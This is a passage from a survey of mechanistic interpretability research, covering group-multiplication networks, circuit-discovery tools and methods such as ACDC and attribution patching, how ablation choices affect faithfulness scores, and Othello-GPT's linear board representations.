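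A representation assigns a matrix ρ(a) to each element a so that the product ρ(a)ρ(b) equals ρ(ab), the matrix for a and b combined. An irreducible representation is one that doesn't break down into smaller ones. According to Chughtai and colleagues, a network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each candidate c by the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of ρ(ab)ρ(c⁻¹), where c⁻¹ is the inverse of c. The trace is largest when c = ab, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations and the trace is 2cos(w(a + b − c)), twice the Clock's score.

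"A Toy Model of Universality" (2023) closely examined one network trained to multiply elements of S5, the group of permutations of five objects. Two of the group's representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's output scores. The matrices for ab, the product of the inputs a and b, could be recovered from the neurons with almost no error. Removing the directions that held the larger representation raised the loss from about 0.000002 to 7.55. Less detailed checks on seven groups and two types of network gave similar results.

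Researchers wanted to know whether networks trained on the same task learn the same things, an idea called universality. All the networks seemed to use the same general algorithm, but their representations varied with the random starting weights. A researcher who had studied one network could not assume that the next would use the same representations.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the set-up but concluded that the networks had learned a different algorithm. Dashiell Stander led the work at EleutherAI, with co-authors also at Brown University and the University of Geneva, so it is institutional work. Chughtai discussed the project with the team, and Nanda told them not to hold back for fear of offending him. The team trained 128 networks on S5 and 100 on S6, the groups of permutations of five and six objects.

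They found that neurons detect cosets. A coset is a block of the group that results from shifting a subgroup, such as all the permutations that move the object in place 5 to place 1. Suppose a neuron tests whether the combined permutation does that, with the right permutation acting first. The right permutation moves the object in place 5 to some place j, and the left permutation moves the object in some place i to place 1. The combination passes the test only if i and j are the same. The neuron adds one number for i and one for j:

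| Place | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left permutation (i) | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| Right permutation (j) | −4 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

If i and j are both 2, the sum is 2 − 2 = 0 and the test passes. If j is 2 and i is 3, the sum is −2 and the test fails. Twenty-five such tests, one for each pair of places, are enough to identify any permutation of five objects. OpenAI researchers had already noticed in 2022 that the output weights of a network trained on S5 clustered by coset, but they did not pursue the observation.

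The two explanations are hard to tell apart because a neuron that is constant on cosets also shows up as a small set of representations in a Fourier analysis. Most of the evidence for the matrix method therefore fits cosets as well:

| Test | Result | Separates the two? |
|---|---|---|
| Compare output scores with the traces | They correlate | No: counting shared cosets gives the same correlation |
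| Remove the important representations | The network fails | No: the coset neurons lie in the same directions |
| Look for the matrices and their product | Chughtai and colleagues reported both; Stander and colleagues found them only for the simplest representation | Disputed |
| Check how neurons vary within a coset | Most barely vary | Yes, for cosets |
| Replace the neurons' ReLU function (negative inputs become zero) with an absolute value | Accuracy stays perfect and loss falls | Yes, for cosets |

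The last test, replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, is the most persuasive because only the coset account predicts that this change will help. A coset neuron has to distinguish zero from everything else, and a ReLU makes this harder by mapping negative inputs to zero.

In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues tried to reconcile the two earlier accounts. Three of the four authors were independent researchers. They found that each network learns small sets of vectors that the representation's matrices only shuffle among themselves, a structure the earlier researchers had missed. For the main representation of S5, the set is five evenly spaced vectors in four dimensions. Each neuron computes the dot product of one of these vectors, after the shuffle, with a fixed vector. The result can have only five values, one for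 each coset, which explains the pattern Stander and colleagues saw. The shuffling follows the representation Chughtai and colleagues identified.

They also tested explanations more strictly, using a program that takes a network's weights and a proposed explanation and calculates an accuracy the network is guaranteed to reach. The guarantee holds even if the explanation is wrong, but the guaranteed accuracy is then low. A good explanation should allow a high guarantee with less computing than trying every input. With their own explanation, the program ran three times faster than trying every input and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the S5 networks. They could not get a useful guarantee from either earlier explanation alone.

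This is the strongest evidence in the dispute, but it is incomplete. A weak guarantee for the other 55% of networks could mean the explanation is wrong for them, or only that the error estimates were too loose. Wu and colleagues call their account a step towards unification.

### What others did with the results

Nanda later said that nothing important in mechanistic interpretability had properly built on the grokking paper, though he still admired its results and considered it among the most rigorous work of its kind. His earlier series of posts suggesting projects to newcomers, *200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, included one set on algorithmic problems and another on training dynamics.

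His remark seems right about practical methods. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) extends the task to as many as five inputs and finds that grokking weakens as inputs are added. It still describes large language models' way of doing modular addition as hard to understand. Other follow-up work also stayed with small networks. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) introduced progress measures for other modular operations and found that different measures work for addition and multiplication. None of this work shows a laboratory using the method on a deployed model.

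The paper has been more influential as a test case than the remark suggests. The MIT, EleutherAI and compact-proof papers all build directly on it, and together they show how a well-supported explanation can be incomplete. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) treats modular addition as a case study in how networks learn algorithms. The 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues includes the paper in its history of the field and has a subsection on progress measures.

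*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) applies the approach to multiplication modulo a prime, where earlier analyses had found no clear pattern and suggested a less interpretable algorithm. Every non-zero number modulo a prime is a power of one fixed number, so multiplying means adding exponents. Modulo 5, for example, 3 is 2³ and 4 is 2², so 3 × 4 is 2⁵, which leaves 2. Power and colleagues had pointed out this equivalence in 2022. A Fourier transform suited to multiplication showed that the network's embedding uses only a few frequencies, as it does for addition.

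Mathematicians are studying why networks find these solutions. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) examines whether training leads a network to a group's irreducible representations. *Math for AI safety* (2026) notes that representation theory proves the algorithm gives the right answer, while the claim that trained networks use it rests on experiments. Nobody can yet predict which representations a given network will learn, and a theory that did so would have to explain the results tabulated in Chughtai and colleagues' paper.

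## Shared software and automatic circuit finding, 2022 to 2026

A one-layer arithmetic network is small enough that a researcher can write the analysis code from scratch. This is harder for language models because each comes with its own code, which usually offers no simple way to store or change the activations between layers. From 2022, people outside the frontier laboratories wrote shared software to solve this problem, and some of them later automated the search for circuits.

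### The tools and who uses them

Neel Nanda began TransformerLens in 2022, after leaving Anthropic. The library loads an open model such as GPT-2 into a standard format with a labelled access point at every head, MLP and layer. Users can save all the activations from a run, or attach a function that changes one of them while the model runs, so ablation and activation patching take only a few lines of code.

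Researchers outside the laboratories have used TransformerLens in published work. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), whose group included people at University College London, Cambridge and FAR AI, loaded one of their test models from it in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, released AutoCircuit, a faster patching library that supports TransformerLens models. Frontier laboratories mostly study their own models with internal code. The better-documented case of a laboratory adopting Nanda's work is attribution patching, described below.

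TransformerLens rewrites each model in its own format, so someone has to add support for every new architecture. The library nnsight, from David Bau's group at Northeastern University, is a common alternative that wraps a model's original code.

ARENA, the Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator, is a training course in London whose exercises are free online. Callum McDougall organised it. Students learn interpretability partly by working through experiments in TransformerLens. A prototype from an ARENA hackathon also grew into a circuit-finding method that beat the leading one on average.

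SAELens and Neuronpedia are both tools for working with sparse autoencoders, networks that split a model's activations into a large dictionary of directions. Joseph Bloom started SAELens, a library for training these autoencoders and running them inside a model. Johnny Lin built Neuronpedia, a website with a page for each dictionary entry that shows the texts that activate it most. Decode Research, co-founded by a scholar from the summer 2024 MATS cohort, now develops both.

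Neuronpedia has the clearest link to a laboratory because it hosts the open-model version of Anthropic's Jacobian lens. SAELens can load the autoencoders that Google DeepMind released for its Gemma models in 2024, which makes them easier for outsiders to use but doesn't show that DeepMind uses SAELens itself.

### The indirect object circuit

Most later circuit work copied a result from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) studied how GPT-2 small continues prompts of the form "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is the indirect object, "Mary". All five authors were at Redwood, so this is institutional work.

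Across 100,000 examples, the model gave the right name a higher score (logit) than the wrong one 99.3% of the time, and the right name's logit was 3.56 higher on average. The team used this gap, the logit difference, as its main measure.

To find the circuit, they worked backwards from the output with a method they called path patching. Ordinary activation patching replaces a head's output for every later component, while path patching replaces it only on the direct route to one chosen component. They took the replacement from the same sentence with three unrelated names, which keeps the grammar but removes the information about who is giving the drink to whom.

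The main part of the circuit works in three steps:

1. Some heads notice that "John" has appeared before. They attend from the second "John" to the first, or to the word after it.
2. Four heads in layers 7 and 8 read this signal at the end of the sentence and make later heads pay less attention to "John".
3. Three "name mover" heads in layers 9 and 10 attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output.

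The heads in step 1 mostly pass on the position of the first "John". When the researchers patched in these heads' outputs from sentences with that position changed, the logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the heads in step 2. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

The full circuit has 26 of the model's 144 heads, in seven classes. Two heads lower the right answer's logit, perhaps to make the model less confident when it is wrong. Eight others are backups that took over the copying when the team knocked out all the name movers at once, so the logit difference fell by only 5%.

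Wang and colleagues tested the circuit against three criteria:

- Faithfulness: the circuit alone should do the task about as well as the whole model. With everything outside the circuit set to its average over the three-name sentences, the logit difference was 0.46 below the model's 3.56, so the circuit kept 87% of the performance.
- Completeness: if one removes the same heads from the circuit and from the model, the two should still behave alike. They did for randomly chosen heads and for whole classes. When the team searched for the worst case, the two differed by up to 3.09, which is 87% of the original logit difference.
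- Minimality: every head should matter in some test. Each one changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value.

A smaller circuit without the backup and negative heads came within 0.1 of the full model, closer than the final circuit did, but it did worse on the easier completeness tests. A high faithfulness score therefore doesn't show that a circuit includes everything the model uses. The researchers left the MLPs intact, and removing all of them after the first layer made the model fail.

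The explanation led to a correct prediction. If the model relies on spotting repeated names, repeating "Mary" should confuse it. After the team added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the added sentence mentioned John. Wang and colleagues acknowledged that someone could have thought of this trick without knowing about the circuit.

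Other researchers then followed the same procedure for narrow tasks, including picking a later year with GPT-2 small and filling in variable names in Python documentation with a small model. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) still uses the indirect object task because its answer is a single token and published circuits are available for comparison.

The circuit is a poor test for AI agents meant to find circuits themselves, because it is so well known that an agent could score well by reciting the published account. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an answer in which GPT-5 describes the circuit, refers to TransformerLens tutorials and wrongly credits the original work to Anthropic.

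### ACDC

Finding the indirect object circuit took a long series of patching experiments, each chosen by hand. Arthur Conmy and colleagues automated this search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery). Conmy had worked on the original circuit at Redwood but was independent by then. His co-authors worked at two universities and FAR AI, and Redwood supported the project, so it was only partly independent.

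The researcher still chooses the task, a set of prompts, a matching set of altered prompts and a threshold τ. ACDC then does the following:

1. It treats the model as a graph. The nodes are heads and MLPs, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that reads its output.
2. It runs the altered prompts and stores every activation.
3. Starting at the output and moving towards the input, it takes each edge in turn and replaces what flows along it with the stored activation.
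4. It measures how far the model's predictions have moved, using KL divergence. If the distance has grown by less than τ, it removes the edge for good. Otherwise it puts the edge back.

In symbols, with G for the full model and H for the graph that remains, ACDC removes an edge if

KL(G, H without the edge) − KL(G, H) < τ

Suppose τ is 0.05 and the remaining graph is at a distance of 0.10 from the full model. Removing one edge raises the distance to 0.12, so ACDC discards it. Removing the next raises it to 0.30, so that edge stays. Because each test starts from the current graph, many small increases in distance can add up, and the order of the tests can matter. Conmy and colleagues saw the order change their results in one experiment.

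Their main result is on the years task, in which GPT-2 small continues "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges, and earlier researchers had found all 68 by hand. These edges covered all five types of component in the manual circuit. On the indirect object task, one run kept nine heads, all among the 26 in the Redwood circuit. That run took 8 minutes on a single A100, a data-centre GPU. Runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took several hours.

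Performance depended heavily on the settings. The table gives ACDC's area under the curve, which measures how well it separates edges in the manual circuit from other edges across all thresholds. A perfect score is 1, and random guessing gives about 0.5.

| Task | KL divergence, altered prompts | Task's own metric, altered prompts | KL divergence, zeros in place of activations |
|---|---|---|---|
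| Python documentation | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.91 |
| Years | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| Indirect object | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.54 |

With the settings in the first column, ACDC beat both of the older methods adapted for comparison, on all three tasks. However, the 68-edge result came from a run with the task's own metric, and that setting did no better than chance across all thresholds. The result shows what ACDC can find with a well-chosen threshold, but a researcher who doesn't already know the circuit can't use it to choose the threshold.

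ACDC also tended to miss the heads that push against the right answer. On the indirect object task, it found them only with a very low threshold, which also made it keep several heads that the Redwood team had not identified. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a review, credits ACDC with rediscovering complete circuits for both GPT-2 tasks, which overstates Conmy and colleagues' own results on the indirect object task.

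### Attribution patching

ACDC needs a separate run of the model for every edge it tests. Nanda proposed a shortcut, attribution patching, which estimates all the effects at once from gradients. A gradient gives the change in the output for a small change in each activation, and one backward pass through the model computes it for every activation. For an activation a and an output measure L,

estimated effect of patching a = (a_altered − a_clean) · (gradient of L with respect to a)

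For example, if the clean activation is (2, 1), the altered one is (0, 2) and the gradient is (0.3, −0.1), the estimate is (−2)(0.3) + (1)(−0.1) = −0.7. Estimating every component's effect takes two forward passes and one backward pass. Nanda's contribution was to apply an existing approximation to patching. Researchers had used it to shrink networks since at least 2016, and Conmy and colleagues pointed out that a 2019 score for ranking attention heads has nearly the same formula.

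Edge attribution patching, which started at the ARENA hackathon, applies the estimate to edges and keeps the highest-scoring ones. Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) described it in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*. Aaquib Syed was at the University of Maryland, and the other two were independent. The method matched the manual circuits better than ACDC on two of three tasks and on average, with far less computing.

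On the Python documentation task, the estimates correlated only weakly with the effects of real patching (R² of 0.27). The benchmark scores how highly a method ranks the edges in the manual circuit, so a method can do well even if its estimated effect sizes are wrong. Syed and colleagues' method also can't use KL divergence, the recommended metric for ACDC. KL divergence is at its minimum of zero for the unaltered model, so its gradient there is zero and every estimate would be zero too. Syed and colleagues got better results by running ACDC on the smaller graph their method had selected, and they recommended using the two together.

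Google DeepMind took up attribution patching in 2024. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) calculated that a prompt of 1,024 tokens gives 2.7 billion neuron activations to test in Chinchilla, a DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. That is too many to patch separately. Nanda, who originated attribution patching, had joined DeepMind by then and was one of the paper's four authors.

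The DeepMind team found two ways in which the gradient-based estimate misses components that matter. The first occurs in attention, where a head converts scores into weights between 0 and 1 with a function that flattens out at both ends. Suppose a score of 8 gives a weight of 0.9997, and patching lowers the score to −2, which gives a weight of 0.12. The weight falls by 0.88, but the gradient at a score of 8 is only about 0.0003, so the estimated fall is 0.003. The team fixed this by recalculating the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the rest of the model, which takes less compute than two extra forward passes.

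The other problem is cancellation between a component's direct effect on the output and its indirect effect through later components. If the direct effect is 1.0 and the indirect effect is −0.9, the total is 0.1, but a small error that turns −0.9 into −1.0 makes the component look irrelevant. To reduce this risk, the team repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and averages the sizes of the resulting estimates.

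The corrected method, AtP*, missed fewer important components than plain attribution patching, which had beaten every other fast approximation tested. The AtP* paper recommended using the method as a filter, then checking the top components with real patching. It also gave a statistical test for how large any missed effects could be, based on patching random groups of the remaining components.

Researchers outside DeepMind have also kept refining the method. The survey *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes a version by Hanna and others that uses integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several points between the clean and altered activations. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) proposes a second-order correction, which accounts for some of the curvature that a straight-line estimate ignores. One of its authors worked on it independently and without funding.

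### How the test changes the score

All these methods depend on ablation, both to find a circuit and to judge it. Joseph Miller of FAR AI and two independent researchers, Bilal Chughtai and William Saunders, examined how much the details matter. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had used the same procedure. Miller and colleagues then varied the test on the indirect object circuit, which had scored 87%:

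| Change to the test | Effect on the faithfulness score |
|---|---|
| Ablate the edges outside the circuit instead of the heads | Much higher, with a median well over 100% when limited to the circuit's token positions |
| Swap in an activation from one altered prompt instead of an average | Lower, though clearly so only when ablating heads |
| Ablate at every token position | Lower |
| Average over more altered prompts | Higher |
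| Calculate a percentage for each prompt, then average | Much higher |

A score over 100% means the circuit's output favors the right name more strongly than the whole model's does. Some combinations of choices gave scores below zero. The result above 100% is the most troubling because it came from ablating edges at the circuit's own token positions, which most closely matches what Wang and colleagues had claimed.

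The last row concerns whether averaging comes before or after taking percentages. If the model's logit difference is 4 on one prompt and 1 on another, and the circuit's is 3 and 2, both average 2.5, so the score is 100%. Taking the percentages first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. On some real prompts, the percentage was in the tens of thousands. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual sentences.

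Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in the Python documentation circuit and in one for recalling which sport an athlete plays. The 87% score therefore depends on both the circuit and the test, and two circuits can't be ranked by scores from different tests. These results don't refute the roles that Wang and colleagues assigned to particular heads, which rest on separate experiments.

The same problem affects the benchmarks for automatic methods. Miller and colleagues studied tiny transformers compiled from written programs, so the correct circuit was known. In one of them, an edge carries only information about token positions, which is the same for every input. The edge looks essential when its activation is replaced with zeros, because that destroys the information, but useless when its activation is replaced with the one from another input, because the two are identical.

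Conmy and colleagues had counted the edge as part of the correct circuit, but their main experiments swapped in activations from other inputs, and ACDC scored poorly. When Miller and colleagues used a reference circuit that matched the ablation, ACDC and both older methods recovered it perfectly. Comparisons against circuits that people found by hand, including the one between ACDC and edge attribution patching, may have the same kind of mismatch.

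Miller and colleagues concluded that the right ablation depends on the question. Replacing activations with averages preserves GPT-2's prediction that a name should come next, so it suits studying how the model chooses between Mary and John. To study how the model predicts that a name should come next, a researcher should replace activations with zeros, which removes that prediction too.

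## Othello-GPT and linear board representations, 2023 to 2026

Board games give interpretability researchers an exact answer to check against, which ordinary text rarely does. The list of moves determines the position, so researchers can test whether a model given only the moves also represents the position. Li, Hopkins and colleagues at Harvard, MIT and Northeastern University did this with Othello in *Emergent World Representations* (2022), which they presented at a conference in 2023. Independent researchers did much of the follow-up to this academic work.

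In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an 8 × 8 board that starts with four discs in the centre. A move is legal only if it traps a straight line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can affect squares far from where the new disc is placed, and a disc can change colour many times in a game. A player with no legal move passes.

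Researchers have claimed that Li and colleagues' model, Othello-GPT, encodes the board, that it does so along simple directions, and that it computes the board state by one coherent procedure. The evidence is strong for the first two claims and weak for the third.

### Reading and editing the board

Li and colleagues trained one version of Othello-GPT on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on games from human championships. Neither version received the rules or the board state. Most later researchers used the version trained on random games. Its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01% of the time, compared with 5.17% for the championship version and 93.29% for an untrained network.

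To check for memorisation, the researchers trained another copy of the model without any game that began with C5, one of the four possible first moves. This removed a quarter of all possible games. The copy's top guess was still an illegal move in only 0.02% of the test positions.

They then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. The table gives the lowest error at any layer:

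| Probe | Untrained network | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Non-linear | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

At the seventh layer, the nonlinear probe had an error of 1.7% on the trained network and 26.2% on the untrained one. If the probe had been working out the board by itself from traces of the moves, it should have had a lower error on the untrained network. Linear probes did only slightly better on the trained network than on the untrained one, and Li and colleagues concluded that the representation was essentially nonlinear.

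They also tested whether the model uses this information. They took the residual stream at the latest move and adjusted it by gradient descent until the probe reported a different colour on one chosen square:

x_new = x − α × (gradient of the probe's error on the edited board)

α is the step size. One edit was not enough, because later layers also read the unedited streams at earlier moves and partly restore the original board, so the researchers repeated the edit at each layer from the fourth to the last.

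The researchers compared the legal moves on each edited board with the same number of the model's highest-scoring moves. They counted every missing legal move and every illegal move as an error, so each wrong move added two errors. Over 1,000 test boards the average was 0.12 errors, or one wrong move in about 17 boards. Without the edit, the model's moves averaged 2.68 errors when scored against the altered board. On another 1,000 boards that legal play could never produce, the averages were 0.06 with the edit and 2.59 without it. The model could not have memorised moves for impossible boards, so this is strong evidence that it calculates legal moves from an internal board.

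Other people have since found board representations in models they trained themselves. The blogger alfredclwong (2025) trained a 6-million-parameter model that predicted legal moves on a 6 × 6 board 99.97% of the time, and recovered the board with linear probes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on the game, including GPT-2, Mistral and LLaMA-2. They report up to 99% accuracy in matching the models' internal features to the board without supervision, and a high similarity between the features that different models learned. They call this considerably stronger evidence than earlier work. It is broader because it covers several architectures, but the editing experiments are better evidence that a model uses its board representation.

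The internal board is less reliable in the version of Othello-GPT trained on championship games. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) describes tests of this version by Vafa and others. When different openings led to the same board, the model did not treat it as the same state, and could predict a move after one opening that it rejected after another. When the testers replaced even a small share of its moves with other legal ones, most of the resulting games were invalid. The version trained on random games did not have these problems.

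*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) cites evidence of a related weakness, that Othello-GPT's board representation is especially fragile when different positions allow the same next moves. For example, a model that confuses two positions differing only in a corner disc makes no mistake on the next move if that disc won't matter for another ten moves. The paper attributes the fragility to the part of the training signal that comes directly from the next prediction, which favours squares that affect which moves are legal now. Two indirect effects help the model learn the remaining squares: later predictions need them, and different predictions share circuits.

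The claim that Othello-GPT encodes the board has held up for the version trained on random games. The evidence is weaker for the version trained on championship games, which already had higher probe errors in the original paper.

### Mine and yours

Nanda reanalysed the released model in March 2023 in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. He reports that the main results took about 20 hours over a weekend and that writing them up took much longer. In a disclaimer, he describes the work as a personal project that does not represent his employer, which he does not name. The disclaimer supports treating the work as independent, though the case is still mixed.

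Nanda suspected that the non-linear probe was too powerful. If models represent features as directions, a linear probe should be able to find any feature the model has already computed. Chris Olah had also doubted the original conclusion, predicting that the probe was calculating the board from some simpler linear representation. Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the original paper, expected the representation itself to be non-linear.

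Some of the model's neurons fired on every other move. Neuron 1393 in layer 5 responded on odd moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even moves when the colours were reversed. In both cases D1 belonged to the opponent and E2 to the player about to move. Nanda concluded from this pattern that the model records whether a disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). This suits a model that predicts moves for both sides, because swapping the colours of all discs turns Black's legal moves into White's.

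A small example shows why a linear probe for black and white fails on such a model. Let m be +1 if the disc on a square belongs to the player to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let p be +1 if Black is to move and −1 if White is. There are four cases:

| To move | Disc belongs to | m | p | Actual colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | player to move | 1 | 1 | black |
| Black | opponent | −1 | 1 | white |
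| White | player to move | 1 | −1 | white |
| White | opponent | −1 | −1 | black |

A linear probe calculates a × m + b × p + c, which should be positive for black and negative for white. The scores for the two black rows are a + b + c and −a − b + c, which add up to 2c, so c must be positive. The scores for the two white rows are −a + b + c and a − b + c, which also add up to 2c, so c must be negative. No choice of weights satisfies both conditions. Along the "mine" direction, the value for a black disc that nobody captures alternates between 1 and −1 from turn to turn.

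A small non-linear probe can separate black from white, because the absolute value of m + p is 2 in both black rows and 0 in both white rows, and two neurons are enough to calculate it. Nanda speculated that the non-linear probe had learned something like this, combining "who is to move" with "whose disc is this".

The linear probes still did better than random guessing because empty squares are easy to recognise. Li and colleagues had noted that whether a square is occupied is a linear function of the moves. On average, about 30 of the 64 squares are empty over the positions the model sees. A probe that recognised all of them and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 73% of the time, not far below the roughly 80% that Li and colleagues measured.

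Nanda then trained separate linear probes on positions with Black to move and positions with White to move. Within each group, a disc's colour determines whether it belongs to the player to move, and the probes were nearly perfect. A probe trained on one group also worked fairly well on the other after he reversed its output.

Later in 2023, Nanda and colleagues trained a single linear probe on positions from both players, with the squares labelled by ownership. These are the accuracies at three layers:

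| Probe | Labels | Layer 1 | Layer 4 | Layer 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | black, white, empty | 74.8% | 75.0% | 74.8% |
| Non-linear | black, white, empty | 88.6% | 97.5% | 98.7% |
| Linear | mine, yours, empty | 94.8% | 99.0% | 99.6% |

A simpler probe trained to label discs as mine or yours beat a more powerful probe trained to label them as black or white. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) applies a stricter test to the model that Li and colleagues released. It compares results with a floor, which is how well one can predict the board without working out any flips. The most informative version of the floor uses who played on each square and how many moves ago, which gives the board as it would look if no disc ever changed colour. If an opponent played on a square six moves ago and the disc has since been flipped, the floor gets that square wrong, and only a model that tracks flips can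 get it right. The paper concludes that the world-model claim holds most strongly with the mine-and-yours labels.

### Editing the board with one vector

If the model stores "mine" and "yours" as directions, it should be possible to edit its internal board by adding a vector, without gradient descent. In his first attempt, Nanda flipped the sign of the residual stream's component along the direction for one square after layer 4, and the moves the model predicted as legal changed as he had hoped. Other edits worked only after he adjusted their strength or layer, and the model often gave the newly legal moves less probability than the original ones. He had looked only at individual cases and called this the weakest part of his investigation.

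Nanda and colleagues then ran the benchmark from the original paper. To turn an opponent's disc into one belonging to the player to move, they added the "mine" direction for that square:

x_new = x + α × d_mine

They edited several layers, because editing too few left the predictions largely unchanged. Over 1,000 boards, adding the vector gave an average of 0.10 errors, compared with 0.12 for the gradient method and 2.72 with no edit. Andrew Lee of the University of Michigan ran all the experiments in that paper.

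During a University of Chicago fellowship, Baldwin trained his own copy of Othello-GPT on 5 million games and tested how far he could edit its board representation (*Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, 2024). With some tuning, adding vectors at a single layer could flip one or more discs, or even fill an empty square, and the model's predictions matched the new board almost perfectly.

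Some edits had side effects. In one position, turning the disc on A1 from white to black should have left the legal moves unchanged. The probe's directions for A1 and B2 were not at right angles, so the edit also turned B2 black in the model's representation, and the model wrongly gave B4 a low probability. Baldwin could not tell whether the model mixes the two squares or the probe had picked up a correlation between neighbours.

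He also replaced the entire board at once. He inverted the probe's matrix to find the 512 numbers that would make it output a chosen position, then overwrote the residual stream with them. Across roughly 28,000 such replacements, layers 4 and 5 gave the cleanest results. After earlier replacements, the model mostly rebuilt the true board from the moves, while later ones removed other things the model had already calculated. That this worked at all suggests that, in the middle layers, the probe's directions contain most of what the model needs to find legal moves.

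Baldwin's last experiment shows that a very accurate probe can give a direction that doesn't control the property separately from everything else. He trained another model on games where each player preferred one corner of the board and took the move closest to it 80% of the time. Probes identified the preferred corner with up to 99% accuracy, but similar probes reached 93% on a model that had never seen biased players, because a player's discs tend to pile up near the favoured corner. Adding the direction for a different corner sometimes changed the model's favourite move but never fully reversed its preference, and it also disturbed the board representation.

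The linear encoding of Othello board squares has held up well when the squares are labelled "mine", "yours" and "empty". Hazineh and others found it even in models with one layer and one attention head, and found that it becomes stronger in deeper models.

### One procedure or many rules

Othello-GPT can't calculate the board one move at a time, using each position to find the next, as a programmer would. It has only eight layers and has to work out the boards for up to 59 moves in parallel. By the time it finishes the board for move 20, the computation for move 21 is finishing too, and it is too late to use the result.

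Nanda and colleagues understood one part of the calculation well. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares players have used to later positions. A probe on the residual stream right after those heads distinguished empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. The model also has a direction that represents whether the latest move flipped a given disc. Subtracting this direction changed the predicted moves. Measured against the board implied by the edit, the predictions averaged 0.49 errors, compared with 1.69 without the edit.

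They also found signs that the model doesn't always calculate the board first. From about move 30, it sometimes worked out the legal moves at an earlier layer than the full board, and this became more common towards the end of the game. Most of the few empty squares left by then are legal moves, so a shortcut may be enough. Editing the model's internal board late in the game still worked, with 0.11 errors compared with 1.99 without the edit. They suggested that the model has several circuits for the same task.

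In July 2024, Jennifer Lin, Jack Schonbrun, Adam Karvonen and Can Rager published the post *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, which they wrote as MATS fellows under Nanda, of Google DeepMind. Their best guess was that the model uses a large collection of independent local rules.

One of these rules starts in the second layer. If someone has just played A4, and B4 and C4 are occupied, a neuron pushes the model's estimates for B4, C4 and D4 towards "yours", meaning the opponent's, because the player who just moved has probably captured that row. The rule also fires when B4 or C4 still belongs to the player about to move, and the model then identifies the squares correctly only in later layers. More widely, the researchers saw the estimate for a square rise and fall from layer to layer.

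They also studied how the model computes legal moves from the board. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that each make a particular move legal, such as an opponent's disc on F1 and one's own on E1, which make G1 legal. They looked for neurons that fire when one of a small group of patterns for the same move is present, and found 610 that did so almost perfectly. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns by a strict standard, and 90.6% by a looser one that also allowed neurons tied to more than one move. Other neurons fired according to the move number, which is useful because corners, for example, cannot be legal in the first few moves.

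Removing a pattern neuron in layers 3 to 6 lowered the probability of its move by an average of only 1.5 percentage points, compared with an average change of 0.03 points for other squares. The post is an interim report, and its results do not rule out a single short algorithm running alongside the rules.

Several readers questioned whether "bag of heuristics" and "algorithm" are opposites. One commenter pointed out that the standard fast circuit for adding numbers also looks like a mass of simple local checks. On this view, the model would be running a neat parallel algorithm if a short description could generate all the rules. Another argued that a transformer cannot reuse finished boards, so it has to work with estimates that are probably right, then correct them later. One reply agreed that Othello-GPT might already be close to the best solution its architecture allows.

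Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, measured how well simple rules about the board explain the model's neurons. Three of the five authors, including Karvonen and Rager, were independent. The team trained a small decision tree for each neuron to predict its activation from up to four yes-or-no tests of the board and the latest move. The trees explained at least 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. The model's predictions stayed accurate when the team replaced these well-explained neurons with their trees, but got much worse when the team removed the neurons.

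They also removed all the neurons whose trees responded to one pattern that makes a square legal. They compared positions containing that pattern with positions where a different pattern made the same square legal:

| Effect on the square's probability | With the targeted pattern | With the other pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Average fall, all 60 squares | 0.057 | 0.031 |
| Fell below 1% of its original value, all 60 squares | 5.8% of cases | 1.5% |
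| Fell below 1% of its original value, without the central squares | 7.7% | 0.76% |

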